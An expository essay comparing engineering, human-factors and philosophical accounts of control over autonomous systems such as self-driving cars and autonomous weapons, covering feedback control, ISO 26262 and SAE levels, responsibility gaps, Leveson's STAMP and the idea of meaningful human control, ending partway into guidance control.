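# Engineering, Human Factors and Social Conceptions of Control over Autonomous Technology

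## How engineering and human factors define control

Autonomous technology selects and carries out actions for some time without step-by-step human direction. The usual example is a self-driving car. The driver controls an ordinary car, but it is harder to say who controls a self-driving one. Candidates include the passenger who entered the destination, the software, the engineers who wrote it, the company that runs the fleet and the authority that allowed the car on the road.

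Most engineers and human factors researchers understand control as the causal power of an operator or a device to bring a system to a given goal. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and the operator is the person who drives, steers or supervises the system while it runs. A group of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, consider this definition, narrow control, too limited for machines that act without direct steering. They defend a wider idea, socially embedded control, in which operators, designers, organisations, public bodies and affected people share control over the system's goals as well as its movements. Much of the disagreement depends on what the narrow definitions were meant to do.

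### The feedback loop

*Feedback Systems*, a textbook for scientists and engineers (Åström and Murray, 2008), defines control as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems". Feedback means that two systems act on each other. In an old steam engine, the shaft spun a pair of balls. When the shaft sped up, the balls moved apart and closed the throttle through a linkage, which slowed the engine. A modern controller uses sensors to measure what the system is doing and a computer to compare the measurement with the desired value and calculate a correction. It then applies the correction and measures again.

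Four quantities describe the simplest version. The set-point *r* is the target value, and *y* is the measured output. The error is the difference between them, and the correction *u* is proportional to the error:

*e* = *r* − *y*

*u* = *K* × *e*

The gain, *K*, sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 50 km/h while the car is doing 40, and each step removes half of the error (*K* = 0.5). The error is 10, so the controller adds 5 and the car reaches 45. The next two steps take it to 47.5 and 48.75, and after seven steps it is within a tenth of a kilometre per hour of the target. A larger gain can make the car overshoot. With *K* = 1.5, the same car goes up to 55, drops to 47.5 and climbs to 51.25. With *K* = 2, it swings between 60 and 40 indefinitely, and above 2 the swings grow.

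The example is simpler than a real car in one respect, since it assumes that the car keeps whatever speed it has. Real cars lose speed to air resistance and need some throttle just to hold 50. If the throttle opening depends only on the present error, then no error means no throttle, and the car settles a little below the set-point, at the speed where the remaining error supplies exactly the throttle it needs. In the second edition of the textbook, Åström and Murray (2020) calculate the shortfall for a test process. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the requested change unmade, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. The standard remedy is a second term that adds up past errors. As long as any error remains the sum keeps changing, and so does the throttle, so the loop can come to rest only where the error is zero. A third term reacts to how fast the error is changing:

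*u* = *K* × *e* + *k*ᵢ ∫ *e* d*t* + *k*_d × d*e*/d*t*

Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97 per cent used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) feedback.

Before building anything, an engineer can use the theory to predict very reliably whether a loop will be stable (so that limited disturbances cause only limited errors), how quickly it will respond, and how well it will cope with a hill or a headwind.

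The engineering definition of control takes the set-point, *r*, as given. On the 1958 Chrysler Imperial, one of the first cars with cruise control, the driver chose the speed by turning a knob that adjusted a spring, and people set a household thermostat with a dial. The operator's command also enters from outside in Åström and Murray's general diagram of a computer-controlled system. In a large plant, one controller may supply set-points to others below it, but its own set-point has to come from somewhere else. A cruise control that holds 50 past a school gate, where 30 would be right, has zero error and is working perfectly by every measure inside the loop.

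### Two meanings of controllability

Engineers also speak of controllability, and they use the word for two properties that have little to do with each other.

The mathematician and engineer Rudolf Kalman formalised the older sense around 1960. It concerns the state of a system, which *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes as the least information about the past needed to predict the past's effect on the future. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. In Kalman's definition, quoted by Gilbert (1963), a system is controllable if some control action can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. LaValle's *Classical controllability* gives a simple example of a system that is not controllable, in which the input can raise a quantity or leave it unchanged but never lower it. A car with an accelerator but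 no brakes or friction would be such a system.

For linear systems there is a test. Write the system as d*x*/d*t* = *Fx* + *Gu*, where *x* is a list of *n* numbers describing the state, *F* says how the state develops by itself and *G* says where the inputs enter. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[*G*, *FG*, …, *F*ⁿ⁻¹*G*]

has rank *n*, that is, when its columns point in *n* independent directions. Take the car with position and speed as its state and with force, forwards or backwards, as its input. *G* is then (0, 1), because force changes speed directly, and *FG* is (1, 0), because speed in turn changes position. That makes two independent directions for two state variables, so the car passes. A system fails when some part of its state lies beyond the reach of the inputs. If a cruise control keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, the speed of that vehicle belongs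 to the state, and nothing the following car does with its throttle will alter it.

Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, separates two properties that this definition combines. A state is controllable if inputs can bring it to zero, and reachable if inputs can produce it starting from zero. The two properties coincide for linear systems in continuous time whose laws do not change. Kalman also states that a designer can choose the feedback in such a system to get any desired pattern of response, including how fast errors die away, if and only if the system is controllable. An engineer can therefore check controllability first to learn whether the design problem has a solution. The check establishes that a suitable input exists, but not that a person could find it in time or that the desired state is a good one.

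Carmakers use the word differently. ISO 26262, the international standard *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated mobility, gives the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with help from outside measures. Those people may be the driver, the passengers or someone near the vehicle. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that analysts sort hazards into four classes, C0 to C3, by how well average drivers could control them, though sometimes it is a pedestrian who reacts, by jumping aside.

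*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on the hazards of motors built into a car's wheels, explains how analysts combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible harm and with exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault matters. The result is one of four integrity levels, A to D, with D bringing the strictest safety requirements. The method directs engineering effort to the faults that people are least able to prevent from causing them harm.

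A car whose engine dies on an empty road has lost controllability in Kalman's sense, since no input will now raise its speed, yet nearly any driver can roll it safely onto the verge. A sudden full lock of the steering at motorway speed may leave the car recoverable by some sequence of inputs, but no average driver would survive it. The safety standard's measure of controllability depends on people as much as machines, which causes problems once people stop driving. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, point out that without a human who can intervene, analysts must either treat the hazard as uncontrollable or depart from the standard. A component unrelated to the automation may then face much stricter requirements, even though it fails in the same ways as before. They suggest that a revised definition could avoid this, provided it introduces no new risks.

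### People who supervise machines

Human factors researchers have long studied arrangements in which a person no longer works the controls. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, called the main one supervisory control. The machine does the task, while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. In his strict 1992 definition, a computer closes the control loop by itself, and one or more people program it from time to time and continually receive information from it. The supervisor may watch a process that runs on its own and adjust it when necessary, or the machine may carry out one instruction at a time, reporting back and waiting for the next.

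In the feedback loop, the supervisor supplies *r* and runs a second, slower loop around the fast one. This arrangement suits a robot working far away. A person steering such a robot by hand over a delayed connection would keep correcting errors that were already out of date, and the loop could become unstable. If the robot makes the fast corrections itself, the delay only limits how often the supervisor can assign new tasks and check the results. Supervisory control also lets engineers automate a job gradually, leaving the unsolved parts to the person.

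A related shorthand describes a person as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must act or approve before the machine proceeds. A person on the loop watches the machine proceed by itself and can stop it. When the person is out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone monitoring it who could step in. Human factors researchers also apply "out of the loop" to a supervisor who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. The labels describe a person's place in the process but not how well that person can do the job.

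In 1985, the traffic psychologist John Michon proposed dividing driving into three levels. Strategic planning covers choices such as destination and route. Tactical manoeuvring covers actions such as overtaking or turning. Operational control is the moment-to-moment use of the steering wheel and pedals. Each level coordinates and constrains the ones below it, so a decision to leave the motorway leads to a lane change, which leads to movements of the wheel.

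Michon described what drivers do. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) turn his description into a definition of control, under which an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle's behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The agent can also be software, which is in operational control as long as the car does what the software commands. They find the scheme well suited to describing partial automation, in which the machine takes over the lower levels and the driver keeps the strategic one, but they go on to argue that it is too weak as a definition of control.

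J3016, a taxonomy from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation by how much of the driving task the system performs and what the person in the driver's seat still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or regulates speed | Drives, doing the rest |
| 2 | Steers and regulates speed | Supervises constantly, steps in as needed, and still counts as driving |
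| 3 | Drives under specified conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under specified conditions and copes with its own failures there | Need not take over under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not take over |

The SAE taxonomy gives manufacturers, regulators and researchers a common vocabulary. The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, because the human is driving at every level up to 2, even if the car does all the steering, but not from level 3 upwards. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) notes that people need new skills to deal with automation at every level up to and including 3, and that current driving education may not teach these skills. An SAE level describes how driving is meant to be divided between human and car, so two level 2 cars can differ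 greatly in how well real drivers manage to supervise them.

The three schemes describe control differently in a level 4 robotaxi with one passenger in the back seat. In Michon's terms, the passenger has some strategic control because they chose the destination, and the software has the rest. In SAE's terms, the passenger is not driving at all. An analyst applying ISO 26262 would look for someone able to react to a fault and might find only a pedestrian. Each answer is reasonable given its scheme's purpose, but together they don't settle who had control if the taxi hits a cyclist.

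### Responsibility gaps

After such an accident, people want to know who should have prevented it. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, list the possibilities: the user should have intervened, the organisation that deployed the system should have caught the error, the designers should have built the system differently, or legislation should have kept it out of use. A responsibility gap occurs when no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

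The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise his argument, we may fairly blame a person for a bad outcome only if that person could to some degree predict and control what happened. A machine that learns is hard to predict and control for everyone who deals with it, including its makers. There may therefore be no one we can fairly blame, even when the harm is serious and the machine plainly caused it. This argument makes the definition of control morally important, because whoever decides what counts as control also decides who is a candidate for blame. If only direct steering counts, as in the older road traffic conventions, very few people are candidates for blame when the robotaxi causes harm.

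Matthias was concerned with culpability, or who is to blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later argued that this is one of four kinds of gap. In the robotaxi case, there is a culpability gap if nobody could have foreseen the manoeuvre that killed the cyclist. There is a moral accountability gap if the engineers cannot understand their system's behaviour well enough to explain it to the family. There is a public accountability gap if the official who licensed the fleet cannot explain its behaviour to a body that can question and judge conduct, such as a court or a parliament. Finally, there is an active responsibility gap if the people with a duty to prevent the accident lacked the ability to do so.

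The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one gap may leave another unresolved. A system that produces readable explanations would help the engineers explain themselves to the family, but it would not by itself make anyone blameworthy. Making the car a legal person could settle who pays, but it would not help officials understand the fleet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to presenting such remedies as complete solutions. They also trace the gaps to several causes, some much older than machine learning. Large organisations have always divided work among so many people that no one is clearly responsible for the result, and private companies may take over functions that public agencies used to perform.

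This does not show that less human control always means less responsibility or less safety. Abbink and colleagues themselves warn against overrating human control, pointing out that a self-driving car does not get drunk. Writers on the subject also do not always distinguish harm for which the responsible person is hard to find from harm for which no one is responsible. Some authors, including Simpson and Müller as well as Tigard, deny that AI creates responsibility gaps, or hold that such gaps are unimportant or not new.

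## Why these definitions are judged too narrow, and how engineers reply

Critics make five complaints against narrow definitions of control, often together, though the complaints differ a good deal in strength. Most of these critics write about meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons for human control that is sufficient for safety and for holding people responsible. Authors differ on what it requires. The engineers' reply is older than most of this criticism, since safety engineers were already describing companies, regulators and legislatures as controllers in the 1990s.

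### Goals from outside the loop

Engineers openly acknowledge that narrow control takes the set-point as given. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) define control as having enough influence on a situation to keep it the way the controlling agent prefers. They add that good and bad depend on that agent's reference values. In one of their examples, a drug dealer has effective control of an attack dog, but their example of meaningful control is a police officer with a well-trained police dog. They conclude that control theory alone cannot describe the control that people want over complex and dangerous systems.

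The complaint rests on two premises. The first is that a machine can reach a goal that is not the right one, as with the cruise control at the school gate. The second is that people who ask whether a machine is under control are also asking about its goals. An engineer can dispute the second premise, and may say that choosing the goal is someone else's job. Feedback theory applies equally to an insulin pump and a guided missile because it does not depend on what the goal is, and an engineer can find out whether the pump will be stable without a theory of good goals.

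That answer works well as long as the someone else is easy to identify. In a car with cruise control, the driver sets the speed. In a self-driving car, the passenger supplies only a destination. The software sets the speed past a school, the gap beside a cyclist and the time to wait for a hesitant pedestrian, all from priorities that engineers built in months earlier. These set-points therefore come from the engineers rather than the person in the car. The complaint holds against anyone who takes the operator's goal as given and looks no further, but it does not show that the definition gives wrong answers to the questions engineers use it for.

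### One operator and one machine

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object that classical accounts such as Michon's focus on the controller and their ability to influence the vehicle. They prefer to start from the sociotechnical system, which is a technical device together with the people, organisations, rules and surroundings it depends on to work. For a car, this includes traffic lights, road signs and informal customs among drivers. Designers, policy-makers and society as a whole can then share control of a car, provided it is designed to respond to their intentions. On this view, human control over a car could even increase while people do less of the driving.

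Military targeting shows what a focus on the operator can miss. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human factors researcher Schraagen discusses drone operations in Afghanistan, where public attention went to the pilots but other people, known as "the customer", chose the targets. Drawing on work by Merel Ekelhof, he describes targeting as a process that may occupy hundreds of people for months. The question of whether the pilot controls the drone covers only the very end of this process.

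The complaint is unfair, though, as a description of engineering and human factors in general. Sheridan's definition of supervisory control allows for several supervisors, and ISO 26262 takes account of the pedestrian who jumps aside. Flemisch and colleagues cite research on cockpit crews, on pairs of air traffic controllers who divide planning from radar work, and on tank crews in which the commander picks the next target while the gunner fires at the present one. Everyone in these studies is on duty while the machine runs, and none of them works in a design office or a parliament. The complaint is fair if it means that narrow control is exercised close to the machine in time and place.

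Some accounts of meaningful human control are narrow in the same way. They treat it as a relation between a single controller and a single system, and cover only what that person needs to intervene effectively. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes a framework for autonomous weapons that covers knowledge of the weapon and the situation, the choice of weapon, limits on where and how to use it, the ability to predict its effects, accountability, and assessment. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds it striking that the operator is the only human agent in this framework. It leaves out society and government, an omission he believes was deliberate.

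Calvert overstates the point slightly, because Kwik expects both the operator and the commander to understand the weapon thoroughly. Still, both belong to the force that uses it. Kwik lists failures of awareness such as poor training, excessive trust in the AI and ignorance of the surroundings, and attributes them all to "the controller". This limit may be reasonable, because an officer about to approve an attack needs to know what to check before launch and can do nothing at that moment about how parliament regulates arms purchases. But the word "meaningful" in a framework's title evidently doesn't guarantee that it covers anyone beyond the people nearest the weapon.

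### Pressing a button when a light goes on

The best-known complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" is that a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two writers on military technology. A person sits at a console and presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The weapon does not fire without this person, but the person has no information with which to judge the attack and no other option. A person may also have real influence over one part of a chain of events but not over the part that matters more morally.

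Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even a substantial causal contribution may not be enough, because the person may be mentally unable to respond properly in the circumstances or may misjudge what the system can do. They connect this with the law, where some forms of liability for damages require little more than a causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government cannot satisfy these requirements just by putting a person at the console so that there is someone to hold responsible. Convicting that person would be unfair and difficult.

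Engineers who apply their narrow definition of control properly would reach the same verdict as the philosophers, that the button-presser is not in control. Suppose a technician replaces the person with a wire from the light to the button. The weapon behaves as before, except that it may fire a little sooner. An engineer drawing the loop would therefore treat the person as part of the firing mechanism and look for the controller in whatever switches on the light. The example refutes only the view that a person who is in the loop must be in control.

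The argument about causal contribution is a stronger objection to these definitions. A driver with working brakes may wrongly believe that the car will stop by itself for a stationary lorry. The car passes Kalman's test because a suitable input exists, and the driver is physically able to supply it but sees no reason to brake. To decide whether this driver is to blame, we would need to know what the manufacturer had told them, what they should have understood and whether an ordinary person could have reacted in time. Only the last question resembles anything in the engineering definitions.

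Engineers mostly accept this. Flemisch and colleagues would say that a person has meaningful control only if they have enough ability, freedom of action and authority. They warn against what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an arrangement that makes people answer for a machine they lack the ability to control. By contrast, they also discuss a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly, whom we still blame for drinking while knowing they would have to drive. Causal power at the moment of the accident is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for blame, and assigning responsibility requires looking at more than narrow control.

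### Loose reins

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's remaining two complaints concern the definition of control that they derive from Michon's three levels. A vehicle satisfies it by responding to an agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and any one of these is enough. A passenger who enters an address therefore has control, because the car responds to the passenger's plan. They call this notion "lowly demanding" because it can count people as in control when they are holding "very loose reins". The passenger's plan takes effect through processes that the passenger neither understands nor directs. An official who relied on this definition might approve a car as under human control even though nobody could notice that it was about to do something the passenger would have forbidden.

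Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are criticizing their own paraphrase of Michon's levels, and they concede that it is unclear how far those levels amount to a general notion of control. The paraphrase also treats control as a matter of degree, so it gives the passenger a little control, which seems correct. Their criticism does apply to anyone who treats a little control as enough, such as a company that denied its own responsibility by pointing to the passenger's choice of destination.

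The last complaint is that the scheme treats human and artificial controllers alike, since software can have operational control just as a driver can. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that only humans can bear responsibility for what a technical system does wrong, so a definition that ignores the difference can produce responsibility gaps. Their premise is slightly too strong, since courts also hold companies liable, but nobody can sensibly reproach software or make it pay damages.

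The complaint is accurate, but engineers ignore the difference on purpose. Norbert Wiener, whose 1948 book introduced cybernetics, wanted a general account of control in animals and machines. Flemisch and colleagues follow him and draw the same basic loop for "Human OR Computer". With one vocabulary for both, an investigator can say that a car was under software control until two seconds before a crash and under the driver's control afterwards. That statement may be true and useful, but it is a mistake to assume that responsibility passed to the driver at the same moment as control.

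### From parliament to the work floor

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had long since extended the engineering idea of control beyond the operator. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he looks back on several decades of work that began at Risø National Laboratory with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led his group to study operators and their displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and eventually the laws by which society tries to influence managers. Finally, the group returned to control theory and applied it to all these people together.

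Rasmussen's hierarchy runs from government through regulators and associations, the company, its management and its staff to the hazardous work itself. Each level acts on the one below it, through laws, regulations, company policy, plans and physical actions. Information travels back up in work reports, operations reviews, incident reports, accident analyses and public opinion, so each pair of neighbouring levels forms a feedback loop. Rasmussen wanted researchers to follow a particular hazard through all the levels. Political scientists, management researchers, psychologists and engineers had usually each studied a single level, with little regard for the technology at the bottom when they studied the upper ones.

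The loops work at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management and legislation changing slowest. Outdated information can make matters worse, as it does for a person steering a distant robot by hand. Rasmussen's group often found that workers adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. Workers also don't follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by doing so. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice.

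Rasmussen thought that such adaptation moves an organisation towards the edge of safe operation, even if nobody intends it, because management pushes for efficiency and workers look for the way of doing a job that takes the least effort. He illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. People in different departments made these decisions to save money or time, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

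The example comes from an investigation after the event, when patterns are easier to see, so it does not establish that every organisation drifts in this way. But the complaint about one operator and one machine plainly does not apply to Rasmussen. His hierarchy also shows why autonomous technology makes the upper levels more important. A driver corrects a mistake within seconds. Without a driver, the software has to make every correction at that speed, and the remaining people act through updates, company policies and permits, which take days or years.

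### Leveson's four conditions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned this way of thinking into a method called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety means enforcing constraints on what a system may do, such as "the train must not move while its doors are open". Controllers at every level, from software to legislatures, enforce constraints on the level below. An accident means that this enforcement failed somewhere, which can happen without any component breaking. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

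In Leveson's account, a controller needs a goal, the power to act on the process it controls, a model of how that process works, and a way to observe its state. She takes these conditions from general systems theory, and they apply equally to a thermostat and a public authority. The table shows how they apply to a driver and to an imaginary regulator of self-driving cars.

| Condition | Driver using cruise control | Regulator of self-driving cars |
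|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep to a safe speed | Keep serious injuries below the rate for human drivers |
| Power to act | Pedals and off switch | Refuse or withdraw permits, restrict areas and weather, order recalls |
| Model of the process | Knows roughly how the car responds | Understands the software, the companies and other road users |
| Observation | Speedometer and view of the road | Crash and near-miss reports, mileage, inspections |

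A regulator may formally satisfy all four conditions and still lack control. Its powers may be too blunt. If it can ban a whole fleet but cannot restrict the fleet to dry weather, officials would hesitate to ban it over a small fault. The regulator's goal may also be unclear. If a law requires it to protect road users and promote the industry without ranking the two, officials will have to decide case by case which comes first.

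A fleet's safety is difficult to observe because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that human drivers kill one person per 100 million kilometres, and that a new fleet has covered 10 million kilometres without a death. Human drivers would on average have caused 0.1 deaths over that distance. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is *e*^−0.1, or about 90 per cent, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would usually also have a record with no deaths. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death, since *e*^−3 is about 0.05. A thousand cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would take a thousand days to cover that distance.

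The regulator's model of the process goes out of date in the meantime. If the company changes its software every six weeks, the thousand-day record mixes more than twenty versions, most of them no longer on the road. The regulator therefore needs signs of trouble that appear more often than deaths, such as hard braking or near misses with cyclists. Leveson recommends such leading indicators for detecting a drift towards higher risk before it ends in an accident. However, someone has to show that fewer near misses go with fewer deaths.

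Lecture notes on STAMP from MIT OpenCourseWare add that accidents often happen when a controller's model of the process is wrong, and they distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. All four are easy to imagine for the regulator:

- It fails to suspend a fleet with a known fault.
- It grants a permit to a car that cannot detect pedestrians at night.
- It orders a recall months too late, or allows driving in snow before the tests are complete.
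- It lifts a restriction before every car has received the repair, or keeps one so long that passengers go back to a more dangerous way of travelling.

Leveson's four conditions also answer the complaint that engineering definitions of control are too easy to meet. They give engineers a stricter test, whether or not the paraphrase of Michon is fair. The button-presser has one available action, but no model of the weapon's task and no view of the target. A passenger who has entered an address has a goal and perhaps a button to stop the car, but knows nothing about how the software works and may be reading a newspaper. Under Leveson's conditions, the passenger controls the route but not the manoeuvres.

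### Control without blame

Under STAMP, finding a controller is still different from finding someone to hold responsible. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes recommend the same loop for software and human behaviour. That suits accident prevention, since a pilot and an autopilot can both go wrong because they have a mistaken model of what the aircraft is doing. Leveson deliberately leaves the moral question aside: "Blame is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one."

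She has practical reasons for this. Investigators looking for a culprit tend to stop when they find one. If the investigators of the space shuttle *Challenger* accident had stopped at the failed seal in its booster rocket, they would have missed the political and economic pressures behind the decision to launch, and the poor reporting of problems. Judgments of cause also vary with the person judging. In research Leveson cites, people high in an organisation tended to blame workers, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation. Analysts mostly attributed near misses to technical faults, but more often blamed operators when similar events caused losses.

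Engineers and philosophers also disagree about how accountability affects safety. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio expect a stronger connection between people and machines to bring both better safety and clearer accountability. Leveson regards blame as "the enemy of safety", because frightened people tell investigators less. One of her examples gives her view some support. NASA runs a confidential system to which pilots report incidents, and in a study of nine years of helicopter reports, the largest category was breaches of federal aviation rules. NASA's researchers thought this might reflect reporters' wish to gain immunity rather than the true share of breaches. That suggests people report more freely when reporting protects them. It does not show that all accountability discourages reporting, and a duty to explain a decision to a regulator differs from a threat of prison.

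Distinguishing the four kinds of responsibility gap clarifies the disagreement. An analyst using STAMP can find out who had a duty to prevent an accident and whether they had the power, knowledge and information to do so. This does much to close an active responsibility gap, but it leaves the culpability gap open, because a person who had all the means to prevent a harm may still have a good excuse. The complaint about human and artificial controllers therefore applies only to those who expect an account of control to settle who is to blame, and Leveson does not offer hers for that purpose.

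### Control before the machine starts

Designers and legislators do much of their work long before a machine acts. Flemisch and colleagues include this work in a bow-tie model, named after a diagram that safety engineers use to analyse accidents. The critical event is in the middle, with everything that leads up to it on the left and its consequences on the right. Around the middle they draw nested layers, from the person and machine through systems of systems, organisations and societies to the whole planet. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal aspects run across all the layers.

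The model distinguishes direct from indirect control. Under direct control, feedback arrives in time to correct the action, as when a driver is ready to react or a president follows a distant raid from the White House and can call it off. Rules of engagement are an example of indirect control. Officials write them, instructors teach them or engineers build them into software, soldiers or machines act on them much later, and a court may judge the result. In engineering terms, this is mostly feedforward control, in which the controller acts on a prediction and cannot correct the action while it happens.

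Flemisch and colleagues also limit the idea by treating control as stronger than influence and as beginning only above some threshold. As time passes and the system becomes more complicated, the effects of an early decision get harder to predict, until most people would no longer call that decision's influence control. This makes it hard to claim that society controls its self-driving cars. A parliament that passed a general road safety act twenty years ago has influenced how today's cars behave, but hardly controls them. Flemisch and colleagues do not say where the threshold lies. They describe the diagram as a rough mind map that should be judged by how useful it is, so it helps people remember the outer layers but does not measure how much control anyone has there.

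Schraagen is more confident that people can exercise control in advance. He distinguishes platform autonomy, the machine's ability to select and engage targets, from mission autonomy, the human decisions about what it should do and within which limits. One of his examples is the Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends ships against incoming missiles. Its operators set limits for the speed and angle of approach and switch it on. It then fires at anything within those limits, including friendly objects. In his view, people controlled the system when they set the limits, and hundreds of others helped design, test and approve it. A person asked to authorise each shot under time pressure might do worse.

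The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, she argues, but the machine later picks the individuals, and it may not be clear why it picked one rather than another. Schraagen replies that such a weapon has not been properly tested and that no commander should trust it. But in the same chapter he warns that test conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use, and that surprise is always present in the field. Testing therefore cannot guarantee that the limits people set in advance will cover what the machine encounters later. His reply is stronger for systems like the Goalkeeper, which has a narrow task and supervisors who can switch it off, than for a machine that has to tell people apart in a street.

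### Whose goals should count

The first complaint remains because engineers can show how a regulator, a company and a car enforce a constraint, but someone still has to choose the constraint. Suppose one city requires self-driving cars to wait for any pedestrian who might cross, even if traffic backs up behind them, while another requires cars to keep moving unless a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. Both regulators could have clear goals, sufficient powers, accurate models and good information. An analyst using Leveson's conditions would then rate their control equally highly, even though pedestrians and drivers would prefer different rules.

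STAMP is not entirely neutral, because its users aim to prevent losses. An analyst can also use it to expose hidden conflicts, for instance by showing that a company's target for waiting times makes its cars break the regulator's speed limit. But people first have to decide what counts as a loss. Injury obviously does, while delay, surveillance by the cars' cameras and the disappearance of taxi drivers' jobs are open to argument. Leveson accepts that people can legitimately disagree about such things, and that one group may consider a condition unnecessarily hazardous while another considers it safe enough and necessary. She wants accident models to accommodate several viewpoints, but does not say which should prevail.

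Rasmussen goes further by saying that legislation sets priorities among society's aims, which include employment and a healthy balance of trade as well as safety. This accurately describes what legislatures do, but a junta can also pass laws, run inspections and collect accident reports. Whether a particular legislature heard the people its priorities affect, or had any right to decide for them, is a question for political philosophy.

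Schraagen, also replying to Eggert, discusses a similar case in which a dictator could program autonomous weapons to kill civilians. Humans would then be in control of the weapons. Schraagen answers that meaningful human control spreads decisions among many people, so that no single malevolent person holds all the power, and he calls this a form of democratic control. Yet the hundreds of people in a targeting process may all take orders from the dictator. To protect civilians, Schraagen's answer relies on an elected government that can hold its armed forces to account, a condition he adds from political theory. Flemisch and colleagues similarly say that some people can have meaningful control of a system while it behaves in ways that others find unacceptable. They ask designers to name the stakeholders whenever they use the term, but give no rule for choosing between stakeholders who want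 different things.

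## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach control from the philosophy of moral responsibility. An engineer asks whether someone can bring a system to a given goal, whereas they ask whether the system would behave differently if people had good reason to want something different. The cruise control that holds 50 past the school gate fails this test because it would hold 50 whether or not children were there.

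### A phrase without a theory

Article 36, a British organisation that works on the regulation of weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as governments were beginning to discuss weapons that select their own targets. Its case rested on the premises that hardly anyone would accept a machine that applied force under no human control, and that a person who only presses a button at a console does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

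The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on at United Nations meetings about conventional weapons. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recount, Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under such control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. But people who accepted the phrase drew opposite conclusions from it. Roorda thought that commanders would keep meaningful control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, even if nobody took part in the attack itself. O'Connell and Asaro insisted on a human decision shortly before each attack. Settling this disagreement required a theory of what the control was for.

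The wording also leaves open who exercises control and over what. "Meaningful" can describe the control or restrict who may exercise it, as when a hospital lets only radiologists overrule software that reads X-rays. The control may cover a system's training data, where people may use the system, or a single output. A designer, an operator and a legislator could each claim meaningful control of the same machine and mean different things. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, still describes the concept as vague and contested among lawyers.

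### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the debate about free will. Incompatibilists hold that people are responsible for an action only if their decision escaped the ordinary influence of genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for an action even if it has such causes, provided the causes are of the right kind. Compatibilism suits actions that people carry out through machines. If responsibility doesn't require a special human power to act independently of prior causes, then people don't automatically lose responsibility by handing part of a decision to a machine.

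The version they adapted comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism behind it, meaning the decision process that actually led to it, is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

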